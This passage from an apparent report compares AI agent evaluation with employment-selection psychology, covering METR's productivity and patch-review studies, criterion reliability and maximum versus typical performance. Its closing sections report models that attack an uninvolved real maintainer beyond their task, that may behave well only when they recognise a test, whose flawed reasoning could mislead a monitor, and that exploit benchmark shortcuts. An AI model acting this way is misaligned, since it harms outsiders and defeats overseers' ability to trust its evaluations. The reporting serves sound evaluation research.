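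Some tasks also went missing after they had been randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up mainly on long and tedious tasks, the tasks completed without AI were easier than the full set assigned, which would again hide some of AI's benefit. Developers who did other work while an agent ran also found it hard to report how long each task took.

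METR's reasoning relies on developers' expectations, because they withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help. Those expectations could still identify the tasks AI suits best, even though the earlier experiment found that developers badly overestimated AI's benefit in general. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some evidence for this in METR's data. The estimated speedup was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. This evidence is weak because TFD tried several cut-offs, preferred one that gave a large difference, and did not report the uncertainty.

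TFD also makes a rough allowance for the missing data. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled those with the largest gains in the sample, the overall speedup would rise from 6% to about 20%. These assumptions were chosen to favour a large speedup, but the estimate could still be too low. It is based on tasks that developers were willing to do by hand, which may not include any like a 20-hour task that AI finishes in 2 hours. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

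Surveys don't ask anyone to give up AI, but they miss the people who don't respond. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, only about 2% of those it emailed responded. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Those who used AI more reported larger gains in value. If enthusiasts were also more likely to respond, the survey overstates the typical gain, whereas the experiment probably understates it because it lost enthusiasts. People also judge their own speed poorly, which adds an error that a higher response rate would not fix.

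### Why the correction formulas rarely apply

An employer can say who her applicants were, even if she never recorded the spread of their scores. For AI agents, the applicant pool could be every version that developers trained, every model they released, or every combination of model and harness that someone could deploy. Krsteski and colleagues collected data on 343 models and 221 harnesses, which would make more than 75,000 combinations, but they have results for only 745. Each definition of the pool gives a different spread of scores and therefore a different correction. Outsiders can't measure the spread among unreleased versions. With results for only a few models, even a correction that used the right spread would be very imprecise.

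A buyer with a shortlist is better off, because the shortlist is the pool she is choosing from. If a study reports how widely its agents' scores varied, she can compare that with the spread on her shortlist and adjust the study's correlation, usually downwards. She still has to assume that the same straight line relates scores to work performance in both groups, which is doubtful if the study mixed several generations of agents or her candidates all score near the maximum.

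The formulas don't apply to missing tasks and people. They adjust a correlation for the spread of test scores, but METR's average leaves out an unknown number of tasks with unknown savings. Better data would help more than a better formula. METR proposes shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer developers decline to take part or withhold tasks. It has also considered assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. Developers would then have less reason to choose among tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would have even more reason not to take part. Another option is to set everyone the same tasks, which would prevent withholding but require the researchers to show that those tasks represent the developers' real work.

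## The criterion problem

Even a study with the right agents and tasks needs a way to tell how good the work is. Psychologists call this the criterion problem and have generally found it harder than building tests. *Procedures in employment psychology* (1926) mentions a study of executives that the investigators had to abandon because they had no sound criterion.

A tester can give every applicant for a mechanic's job the same gearbox, tools and marking scheme. At work, one mechanic services new buses and another services old ones, and each has a supervisor who sees only part of what they do. Psychologists can check a test against later job performance, but Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, points out that there is generally no such standard for checking the measure of performance itself.

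In 1949 the psychologist Thorndike called what an employer really wants the "ultimate criterion" and defined it as "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training". Nobody can score it, but the National Research Council considers the idea a useful reminder that every measure in use is only an approximation. For a coding agent, the ultimate criterion might be everything the company gains from the agent's software over the years, minus the cost of whatever the agent breaks.

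*The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) reviews 75 years of work on the subject. It describes criteria as measures meant to capture how individuals differ in many aspects of their behaviour at work. Researchers use these measures to test theories, and employers use them to manage staff and give feedback. These uses can conflict. It may be good management to give a struggling employee a kind rating to encourage her, but that rating is useless for a validity study.

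### Training or combat

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces used a set of tests to select pilots and judged the tests by how well they predicted who would complete training. The National Research Council recounts that the Air Forces also sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores. More than 70% of this group failed. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed, compared with 24% of those in the highest.

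Navy psychologists under Captain John Jenkins wanted to know whether such tests also identified good combat pilots. They asked 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not want beside them. None of the tests designed to predict success in training predicted these nominations to any marked degree. The Army's measures of combat performance led to the same conclusion.

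The tests may have been better than this result suggests. Combat pilots had already got through selection and training, so range restriction must have weakened the correlations, and nominations by colleagues are noisy. But the tests' impressive results in predicting success in training were clearly no guide to how well they predicted performance in combat. Jenkins later observed that between 1920 and 1940 researchers had published hundreds of articles on predictors and almost nothing on the criteria those predictors were meant to predict.

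### Three faults in a criterion

A criterion is deficient if it leaves out part of good performance, contaminated if it includes something else, and unreliable if repeated measurements disagree.

| Fault | In a human job | In an agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | Grades from written tests in training leave out the handling of equipment | A count of accepted patches leaves out whether the code still works a year later |
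| Contamination | A worker's appearance affects her rating | One agent's patches happen to go to a more lenient reviewer |
| Unreliability | Two supervisors rate the same worker differently | Two reviewers disagree about the same patch |

Unreliability lowers the correlation between test and criterion. Contamination can lower or raise it, and is most harmful when the contaminating factor is related to the test score, as in the work-sample studies where raters knew the test results. Deficiency is most serious when the missing part of the job is related to what the test measures.

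Deficiency and contamination can also make the wrong test look better. If trainees' grades come from written exams, a reading test may predict the grades better than a test of mechanical skill does, even if mechanical skill matters more on the job. Similarly, a company that judges deployed agents by whether their patches pass automated tests will tend to favour benchmarks scored the same way over ones that also score readability.

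A criterion may be deficient because it covers only one part of an organization. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching note from the professional society for industrial-organizational psychology, points out that using a predictor may improve outcomes in one area and harm them in another. A coding agent could help one team release features faster while giving the security team more code to check. A study that measured only the first team's output would count the agent as a success.

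Combining everything into one overall score can make performance harder to predict. *The Relationships Between Traditional Selection Assessments and Workplace Performance Criteria Specificity* (Rojon, McDowall and Saunders, 2015) pooled 67 studies of 48,209 people and found that ability and personality tests predicted specific aspects of performance substantially better than overall performance. A company that wants an agent for bug fixes should probably measure bug fixes separately from general satisfaction with the agent.

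### Correcting for noisy ratings

Supervisors' ratings remain the most common criterion outside the military because they are cheap and easy to get. But supervisors let a general impression influence every part of a rating, rate too generously, and give everyone similar scores. Psychologists tried to fix these faults with rating forms that describe the behaviour expected at each point on the scale, and with forms that hide which quality each item measures. According to the National Research Council, the consensus is that the format makes no consistent difference.

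Researchers therefore correct for the noise, using a formula that goes back to Charles Spearman. Suppose each rating is the worker's real performance plus random error, and the error is unrelated to performance, to test scores and to other raters' errors. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real performance, and it equals the correlation between two raters. Error widens the spread of ratings without changing how they move with test scores, so it multiplies the correlation by the square root of the reliability. Dividing by the same amount reverses the effect:

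corrected r = r / √(criterion reliability)

The average observed correlation for work samples is .26. Correcting it for a reliability of .60 gives .34 (the published .33 probably differs only because of rounding). A reliability of .52 gives .36, and a reliability of .80 gives .29.

The correction removes the effect of random noise but doesn't fix a deficient or contaminated criterion. In Marine Corps data reported by the National Research Council, riflemen's general aptitude scores correlated .51 with their land navigation and .13 with their live rifle fire. Navigation scores were also more consistent on a retest (.73) than shooting scores (.45). Correcting for this inconsistency raises the correlations to .60 and .19, so most of the difference remains. The aptitude test would look about three times as valid if the criterion were mainly navigation as it would if the criterion were mainly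 shooting.

### Which reliability to use

*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) estimated the reliability of one supervisor's rating of overall performance at .52, and researchers used that figure for years. The paper also found that raters agree with themselves more than with each other. A correction for unreliability based on a rater's agreement with herself would therefore be too small, because it would count her personal biases as real performance.

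In 2014, LeBreton, Scherer and James argued that the reliability estimate of .52 was too low, which would make corrected validities too high. Shen and three co-authors defended the estimate the same year. It was based on 40 samples and 14,650 workers. In *Corrections for criterion reliability in validity generalization*, Salgado, Moscoso and Anderson also arrived at .52 by combining three meta-analyses that covered 66 samples in total.

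The newest evidence favours a higher value. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, pooled 132 samples by a method that keeps the largest studies from dominating. They estimated reliability at .65 overall, .57 for managers and .68 for other workers. They advise researchers to use a figure specific to the job or workplace they are studying rather than the average. If reliability is .65, the validity of work samples would be .32.

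The choice of reliability makes little difference to an employer with two applicants. If she hires the higher scorer, she has about a 59% chance of getting the better performer at a validity of .29, and about 62% at .36.

### How much of a rating is about the worker

If performance ratings were much less reliable, estimates of how well selection tests predict performance would rise. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* (Foster, Steel and colleagues, 2024) draws on studies in which several people rated each worker. Researchers can split the variance in such ratings into differences between workers, differences in raters' leniency, and particular raters' opinions of particular workers. Differences between workers accounted for only 20% to 30% of the variance.

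Applicants usually take a test before they meet their future supervisor, so Foster and colleagues argue that scores can predict only the variance in ratings that comes from the workers themselves. They set a ceiling of 25% of the total variance for this predictable part. A correlation of .20 accounts for 4% of the variance in ratings, which is 16% of the predictable part. Four common selection tools together account for 16.4% of the variance, or about 66% of the predictable part.

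In *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, Oh and Le (2024) show that this calculation is Spearman's correction with a reliability of .25, with the result then squared. For work samples, a reliability of .25 would raise the correlation from .26 to .52, almost the old estimate. But a test with an observed correlation of .60 would account for 144% of the predictable variance, which is impossible. Oh and Le also object that no meta-analysis supports .25, and that many put the reliability between .50 and .60.

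In *Same as it ever was*, Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024) explain that the 25% is too low because it covers only what supervisors, colleagues and subordinates all see in the same way. A test can also predict things that two supervisors agree on but a worker's colleagues never notice. When they recalculated the predictable share from the same data, they got 52.5% or 67.7%, depending on whether they treated differences between rating items as error. At 67.7%, a correlation of .20 accounts for 5.9% of the predictable variance, and the four selection tools account for about 24%.

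Ozkum adds in *Do selection tests "really" work better than we think they do?* that the 66% is right only if the tests predict nothing in the rest of the ratings. In Ozkum's simulated data, the tests accounted for 9.8% of the part due to the workers, though that figure depends on the simulation's setup.

The objection from Sackett and colleagues seems decisive for ordinary validity studies, where the criterion is a supervisor's rating and the relevant agreement is between supervisors. It doesn't settle whose view of performance should count. Software maintainers may agree that an agent writes untidy code while the software's users notice nothing wrong. A company has to decide how much tidiness matters before any formula can help.

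### METR's review of AI-written patches

METR's March 2026 study, in which maintainers accepted far fewer AI-written patches than the automated tests did, compared two criteria for the same work.

Of the four open-source maintainers, two work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The 296 patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

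Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the automated tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and checked this by having them review 31 such patches. These covered 27 tasks, and a valid patch had failed the tests on only one of them.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where such projects usually review code, and applied their normal standards with two exceptions. They ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents, and they worked without the projects' automatic checks, which METR couldn't run on old versions of the code.

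The human baseline, an acceptance rate of 68%, comes from 47 patches. On average, the maintainers rated these patches as 90% of the way to acceptable, so probably many of the rejected patches needed only small changes.

The average gap between the automated tests' pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points before METR divided the acceptance rates by that 68%, and 24 afterward. The two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on somewhat under 60% of tasks, and that the maintainers accepted their work on a little over 20%, or roughly a third after the adjustment.

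METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, or didn't fix the reported problem even though they had passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches from it that passed without working properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

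The evidence that acceptance rates are rising more slowly than automated scores is weak. The difference is 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the automated score.

METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the agents can do, because the agents had only one attempt and better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. The study covers one benchmark and one harness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in it. Maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, and their standards may shift as agents write more of the code they review.

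### Adjusting a level and adjusting a correlation

METR's adjustment resembles Spearman's correction, since both divide by a number that reflects disagreement between judges. METR's adjustment changes the estimated level of performance. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, dividing by .68 gives an adjusted rate of 50%. Dividing every agent's rate by .68 doesn't change the agents' ranking or the correlation between acceptance rates and benchmark scores. Spearman's correction changes that correlation but doesn't estimate how many patches are acceptable.

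The 68% isn't a reliability coefficient either. Every human patch in the sample had already been accepted, so there were no earlier rejections to compare with later ones. To estimate reliability, METR would have needed two maintainers to review the same patches. Two scikit-learn maintainers took part, but METR divided the patches between them.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and no bad ones. If they accept a share a of good patches and a share b of bad ones, and accept a share m overall, the share of good patches is

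(m − b) / (a − b)

If m is .23 and a is .68, this gives 34% when b is 0 and 29% when b is .05, meaning that maintainers accept one bad patch in twenty. The human baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so an agent with a raw rate of 34% could have an adjusted rate between 43% and 63%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

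Rating noise is easier to reduce for agents than for employees. The average of k raters has a reliability of kq / (1 + (k − 1)q), where q is the reliability of one rater. If two supervisors each have a reliability of .60, their average has a reliability of .75. An agent can produce hundreds of patches for many reviewers, and most of the random disagreement will average out. But if one reviewer judges all the patches, her personal tastes will remain in the average no matter how many patches there are.

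### Volume of code

Many companies will find it easier to count merged code (code that a project has accepted) than to organize blind reviews. Epoch AI examined 7,524 merged changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked three language models to estimate how long each would have taken an engineer without AI. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier.

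The three models' estimates of which changes would take longer were closely correlated, at .95 to .98. But on the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The estimates can thus be highly reliable in Spearman's sense and still leave it very uncertain how long the changes would take. The models may also share mistakes, which would raise their agreement without making the estimates more accurate. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

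Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa worked out what this implies about researchers' speed. The note gives Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

Kwa's simplest model treats research output as code^β × other work^(1 − β), where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set β at .5, a rough consensus of people asked. If code then rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^.5, or about 2.8. The result depends heavily on β. A β of .3 would give 1.9, and a β of .7 would give 4.3.

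The result depends much less on how easily code can substitute for other research work. If code substitutes poorly, researchers will have moved time out of coding, so an eightfold rise in code means they code about 23 times as fast. They have more time for everything else, and output rises 2.75 times. If code substitutes well, researchers will have moved time into coding, so the same rise in code means they code only 4.8 times as fast, and output rises 2.9 times.

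These calculations assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the real increase is about 4.4 times. In a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code, researchers' output then rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for visualizing a project's tasks, or coding more because it has become fun. Allowing for such problems, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

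Other measures at the same company give different numbers. In March 2026, the median respondent to Anthropic's staff survey reported four times the output. A month later, Anthropic wrote that AI had much less than doubled its overall pace of progress. These figures can all be roughly right, since progress also depends on computing power. By one formula that Kwa cites, a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.8. A benchmark developer who wanted to show that scores predict performance at Anthropic would first have to choose among these measures.

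### Self-reports, approval and revenue

People are poor judges of their own performance. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis covering 37,752 people, found a correlation of .22 between workers' ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings, or .34 after correction. Estimating one's speed with an agent is a different task, but the developers in METR's early-2025 experiment also did it badly. They believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Self-reports could still rank agents correctly if everyone exaggerated by the same factor, but they are less useful if some people are more enthusiastic than others and the enthusiasts choose the agents at the top of the leaderboards.

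User approval, such as the share of answers that users mark as helpful, at least comes from the people the agent is supposed to help. But users can judge only what they notice. Someone who asked for the upload script in APEX-SWE might approve of it because it ran, then learn weeks later that it had scrambled every email address. Dissatisfied users may also stop using the agent, so later ratings would leave them out.

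Judging an agent by its revenue is like judging a salesperson by sales records. A mediocre salesperson with a rich territory can outsell a better one with a poor territory. An agent's revenue similarly depends on its price, its marketing and which products already include it. Revenue may be a reasonable criterion for an investor in the company that sells the agent, but a buyer needs to know how good the agent's work is.

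### Credit for shared work

Most of these measures describe what an agent and a person achieve together. Suppose agent A gets 60% of tasks right on its own and agent B gets 80%. If A's supervisor fixes three quarters of its failures and B's supervisor fixes only a quarter, 90% of A's finished work is right, compared with 85% of B's. Someone who looked only at the finished work would wrongly conclude that A is the better agent.

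When both agents have the better supervisor, B is ahead again, with 95% to A's 90%. But the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5, so a study would need far more tasks to detect it. The finished work also doesn't show that A's supervisor has to deal with twice as many failures as B's.

Foster and colleagues raised a similar difficulty about ratings. An outcome depends on the agent, the supervisor and how well the two suit each other. If each supervising engineer picks her own agent, no calculation can separate these influences. A company could separate them by having every engineer work with every agent on randomly assigned tasks and recording how long she spends on corrections. Even then, the results would apply only to agents with similar supervisors.

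Leaving the supervisor out makes credit easy to assign, as in OpenAI's counts of research tasks that its agents complete unaided (see "What has been measured so far about agent evaluations"). METR also left the supervisor out when it allowed each agent one attempt. But the criterion is then deficient, because in practice a reviewer sends back a patch with comments and the agent tries again. METR suggests a future study that compares how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch. Such a study would include the revisions, but it would also have to count the reviewer's time.

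## Maximum performance, typical performance and behaviour under test

A selection test measures how someone works for an hour or two while being watched. The criterion, which is the job performance the test is meant to predict, covers months of mostly unobserved work, so the two would differ even if job performance were measured perfectly.

### The supermarket cashiers

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) measured supermarket cashiers' speed in two ways. In the test, each cashier checked out standard carts of groceries, knowing that researchers were timing her and wanted her best effort. In daily work, the store's electronic checkouts recorded how fast she processed customers' items. The two speeds correlated at only .14 among newly hired cashiers and .32 among experienced ones. The faster of two cashiers in the test would also be faster in daily work about 54% of the time at a correlation of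 .14, and about 60% of the time at .32.

The test resembled the job almost as closely as a test can, so something else must explain the weak correlations. Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do when trying hard under observation, from typical performance, which is what they do day to day. Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* lists the conditions that Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli set for maximum performance: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the period is short enough for them to stay focused. Nearly everyone then tries hard, so the remaining differences in performance are mostly due to ability. In ordinary work, people also differ in how hard they try and how long they keep it up. Most real situations fall between the two.

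Klehe and Anderson tested this explanation on 138 students, who spent 90 minutes looking up product prices on two retailers' websites. The researchers chose a task that was quick to learn but tedious. Eight other students walked out, calling it too strenuous or too boring. Under maximum conditions, the students put in more effort, and their performance depended more on knowledge and skill and less on how hard each of them tried.

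Field studies support this. In *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, Klehe and Latham (2008) had 167 business students rate one another's teamwork. Ability and motivation both predicted typical teamwork, but only ability predicted teamwork over five days under maximum conditions. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007) found that mental ability was related to maximum but not typical performance among 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees.

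A later meta-analysis found a correlation of .42 between typical and maximum performance. The correlation varied with the complexity of the task but little with the lengths of the periods compared. The true figure could be higher, because mismatched measures tend to lower a correlation. Klehe and Latham quote Sackett's complaint that few studies had measured both kinds of performance in the same way and at the same time.

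A work sample is a test of maximum performance. If the .42 is right, a test that measured maximum performance perfectly, and nothing else, would correlate only .42 with typical performance. The .33 for real work samples looks better compared with .42 than with 1. This comparison is loose, because supervisors' ratings don't measure only typical performance. But the psychologists Guion and Campbell both suggested that the mismatch between maximum and typical performance helps explain why many predictors have low validity.

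### Applicants on their best behaviour

When a job is at stake, applicants change how they behave as well as how hard they try. The psychologist Lee Cronbach, who introduced the distinction between typical and maximum performance for tests, wrote that a suitable employee stays courteous even when she is not "on her best behaviour". An applicant can't fake the ability to repair a gearbox, but she can be patient with a difficult customer for twenty minutes even if she usually isn't. She can also describe herself on a questionnaire as more diligent than she is.

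Job applicants seem to give flattering answers on personality questionnaires. Birkeland and colleagues (2006) pooled studies of these questionnaires and found that applicants scored about .45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness than people who weren't applying for a job. Yet Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996) called the problem a red herring, because allowing for this tendency did not improve predictions of job performance.

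Both findings can be true, and an employer may still have a problem. Suppose a questionnaire correlates .30 with performance when everyone answers honestly. Then a fifth of applicants exaggerate, which raises their scores by one standard deviation regardless of how well they would do the job. The extra spread lowers the correlation only to about .28, but if the employer hires the top tenth, about 55% of those hired will have exaggerated. A validity coefficient averages over all candidates, so it can look acceptable even when the top scores are the least trustworthy. The same could happen on a leaderboard if a few developers inflated their agents' scores.

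### What the three conditions mean for an agent

An agent has no motivation in the human sense, so it doesn't get bored or save its energy for later. But each of the three conditions still has a rough counterpart for agents.

An instruction to try hard corresponds to settings that people choose, such as how much text the model may produce before it answers, how many attempts it gets and which harness it runs in. Knowing that someone is watching corresponds to signs of a test in the text the model reads. Duration matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, not because it tires. In a long task, the harness therefore replaces earlier work with a summary for the model to continue from. The summary may leave out a warning or a limit that the agent came across hours before.

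These counterparts produce gaps between test and deployment that have different causes and need different remedies. The table adds a third gap, caused by flaws in the scoring rather than by any of the three conditions.

| Gap | What differs between test and deployment | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Harness, budget and number of attempts | Ability looks too high or too low |
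| Recognition | Whether the model takes the situation for a test | Conduct usually looks too good, but sometimes too bad |
| Exploitation | Whether there is a shortcut to a high score | Ability looks too high |

### Budgets and repeated attempts

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of publications by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarizes research on the limits evaluators set on agents' computing power. Raising these limits changed how capable the agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

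Counting the best of several attempts can also change which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 40% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, A scores 60% and B scores 40%. With five attempts, A still scores 60%, but B scores about 92%. B's score would be a fair forecast for a company that can run five attempts and tell which one is right, but a company that takes the first answer would do better with A.

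A person's maximum performance is by definition at least as good as their typical performance, but an agent may do better at everyday work than on a test. Evaluators often use a plain harness and a fixed budget to compare models fairly, and a company with a well-made harness may get better results from the same model. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher in Claude Code than in a standardized harness.

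Safety testers have good reason to measure maximum performance. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they could do in the wrong hands. The results are weak evidence of how often a customer with the filters on would see the same behaviour. Of the three gaps, this is the easiest for a buyer to close, because she can run the test with the settings she intends to use.

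### When a model recognizes a test

Every applicant knows that a work sample is a test, so knowing this doesn't give anyone an advantage over the others. But some AI models notice that they are being tested much more often than others do.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for UK AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often each tried to attack someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning for signs that the models doubted what they saw. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in none.

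Two kinds of suspicion could bias these figures in opposite directions. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack because it thinks nobody will get hurt, so its test record may look worse than its conduct in deployment would be. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave well because of that suspicion, so its record may look too good. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it far more often, and they were also the ones that rarely or never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether these newer models are better behaved or just better at recognizing the test.

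Voiced suspicion is also an imperfect measure of whether a model recognises a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of conduct. The question may have prompted some of these answers, or the model may have had the information all along without writing about it. Either way, the fact that it voiced suspicion in 2% of runs doesn't show that it believed the other 98% were real.

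Test results are weaker evidence about real work when a model recognizes the tests, even if recognition doesn't change its behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could produce the same results. Suppose a model of that kind misbehaves in a tenth of real tasks and a tenth of the tests it doesn't recognize, but never in a test it recognizes. If it recognizes none of 100 tests, its chance of a clean record is about 1 in 38,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence against this kind of model. If it recognizes 95 of them, the chance is 59%. A model that never misbehaves would also have a clean record, so the result would then hardly distinguish the two.

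This calculation doesn't show that any real model behaves worse when it thinks it is unobserved. When Järviniemi and colleagues read the runs by hand, they noticed that models generally held back once they had considered that the exercise might be a test of conduct. But the same models often gave other reasons for holding back, mainly that an attack would be harmful or outside their task, and those reasons may have been enough on their own. In separate tests, UK AISI found no spontaneous attempts by two Anthropic models to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they were aware of the evaluation.

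### What a model answers and what it does

The investigation began with an incident in July 2026, when UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with access to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise, and in its reasoning, it treated the maintainer as fictional. UK AISI reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

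Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the model attacked only because it was mistaken about who was real, in which case better information should have stopped it. They went back to the point just before the attack, edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person, and let the model continue in a simulation. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

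With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with all 16, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. It usually stopped attacking only when they also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the models' training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had no access to the training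 data and could not test this.

Selection research offers a modest parallel. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* found a correlation of only .13 between work samples and situational judgement tests, which ask applicants what they would do. This figure rests on just three coefficients and may reflect tests that covered different parts of the job. It is also a correlation across people, so someone who gave poor answers and did poor work would raise it. UK AISI instead compared each model's answers with its actions, and Mythos 5 gave good answers and then acted against them.

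The direct question also couldn't help in choosing between models. All seven consistently answered that an attack would do harm, including Opus 5.5, which held back, and Mythos 5, which attacked every time.

The models' own explanations were not much more helpful. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, such as that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, which many human programmers keep. All the reasoning that the researchers classed as clearly invalid favoured continuing the task. If a model's errors all favour continuing, a monitor that reads its reasoning may accept a bad justification for doing so.

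### Scores earned by a shortcut

A model may also do well on a benchmark without doing the work. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 records of agent runs from 15 benchmarks, looking for runs in which a shortcut left open by the benchmark had led to a misleading score. A language model judged each case, and the researchers checked its verdicts against the record of what the agent did and submitted and what the grader rewarded.

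The researchers found such problems in 67.0% of the runs from Frontier Science, a set of research questions, and in 24 of 36 runs from AutoLab. No other group exceeded 21.7%, and five had none. The Frontier Science figure covers only runs that passed, and the 331 problem cases make up about 34% of all 960 attempts. The 21.7% comes from SWE-bench Verified runs that the researchers had picked because they already looked suspicious, so it isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. On 53 runs that people had labelled by hand, the judge caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from a source.

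Shao and colleagues measured how much a shortcut inflated a score by subtracting the agent's score without the shortcut from its score with it. They could do this in only five cases, where the inflation ranged from .447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest came from a benchmark that gave full marks for an empty submission. Another benchmark listed the variables in a puzzle about cause and effect in an order that revealed the answer, and using that order raised the score from .018 to .639. These are severe individual cases, so subtracting .447 from an agent's average score would not correct it for shortcuts.

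The Frontier Science case is the smallest of the five and the hardest to classify. The agents found the scientific paper that a question came from and copied its solution. These runs scored an average of .850, compared with .403 for other runs. The benchmark is meant to test independent reasoning, so the score is misleading for that purpose. But a company that wants an answer to a technical question would be glad if its agent found the published solution. Whether the shortcut makes the score a poor predictor of performance therefore depends on the job, whereas the empty submission would be worthless in any job.

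Shortcuts can change a ranking when agents use them at different rates. Suppose one agent solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks without shortcuts and uses shortcuts to get credit for half of the rest, while another solves 70% and takes no shortcuts. The first scores 80% and the second 70%, so a buyer who trusts the benchmark picks the weaker agent.

Shao and colleagues found misleading scores in 65.0% of the Frontier Science runs that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed and 69.7% of those that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 passed. The difference could easily be due to chance, and two models on one benchmark are too few to show how widely agents differ. UK AISI found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

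### Cheating as evidence about work

One reply is that the test can still be a good forecast despite this. An agent that cheats on a benchmark may also cheat at work, where it will again meet automated checks that are easier to satisfy than the real requirement. If so, a run in which it cheats gives a buyer a useful sample of its conduct.

The reply is somewhat persuasive. UK AISI's researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning described the setting as simulated. They note that some models describe their setting as simulated even during deployment. A company can't assume that an agent which attacks imaginary people will always recognise real ones. Employers already make a similar inference about people when they use integrity tests.

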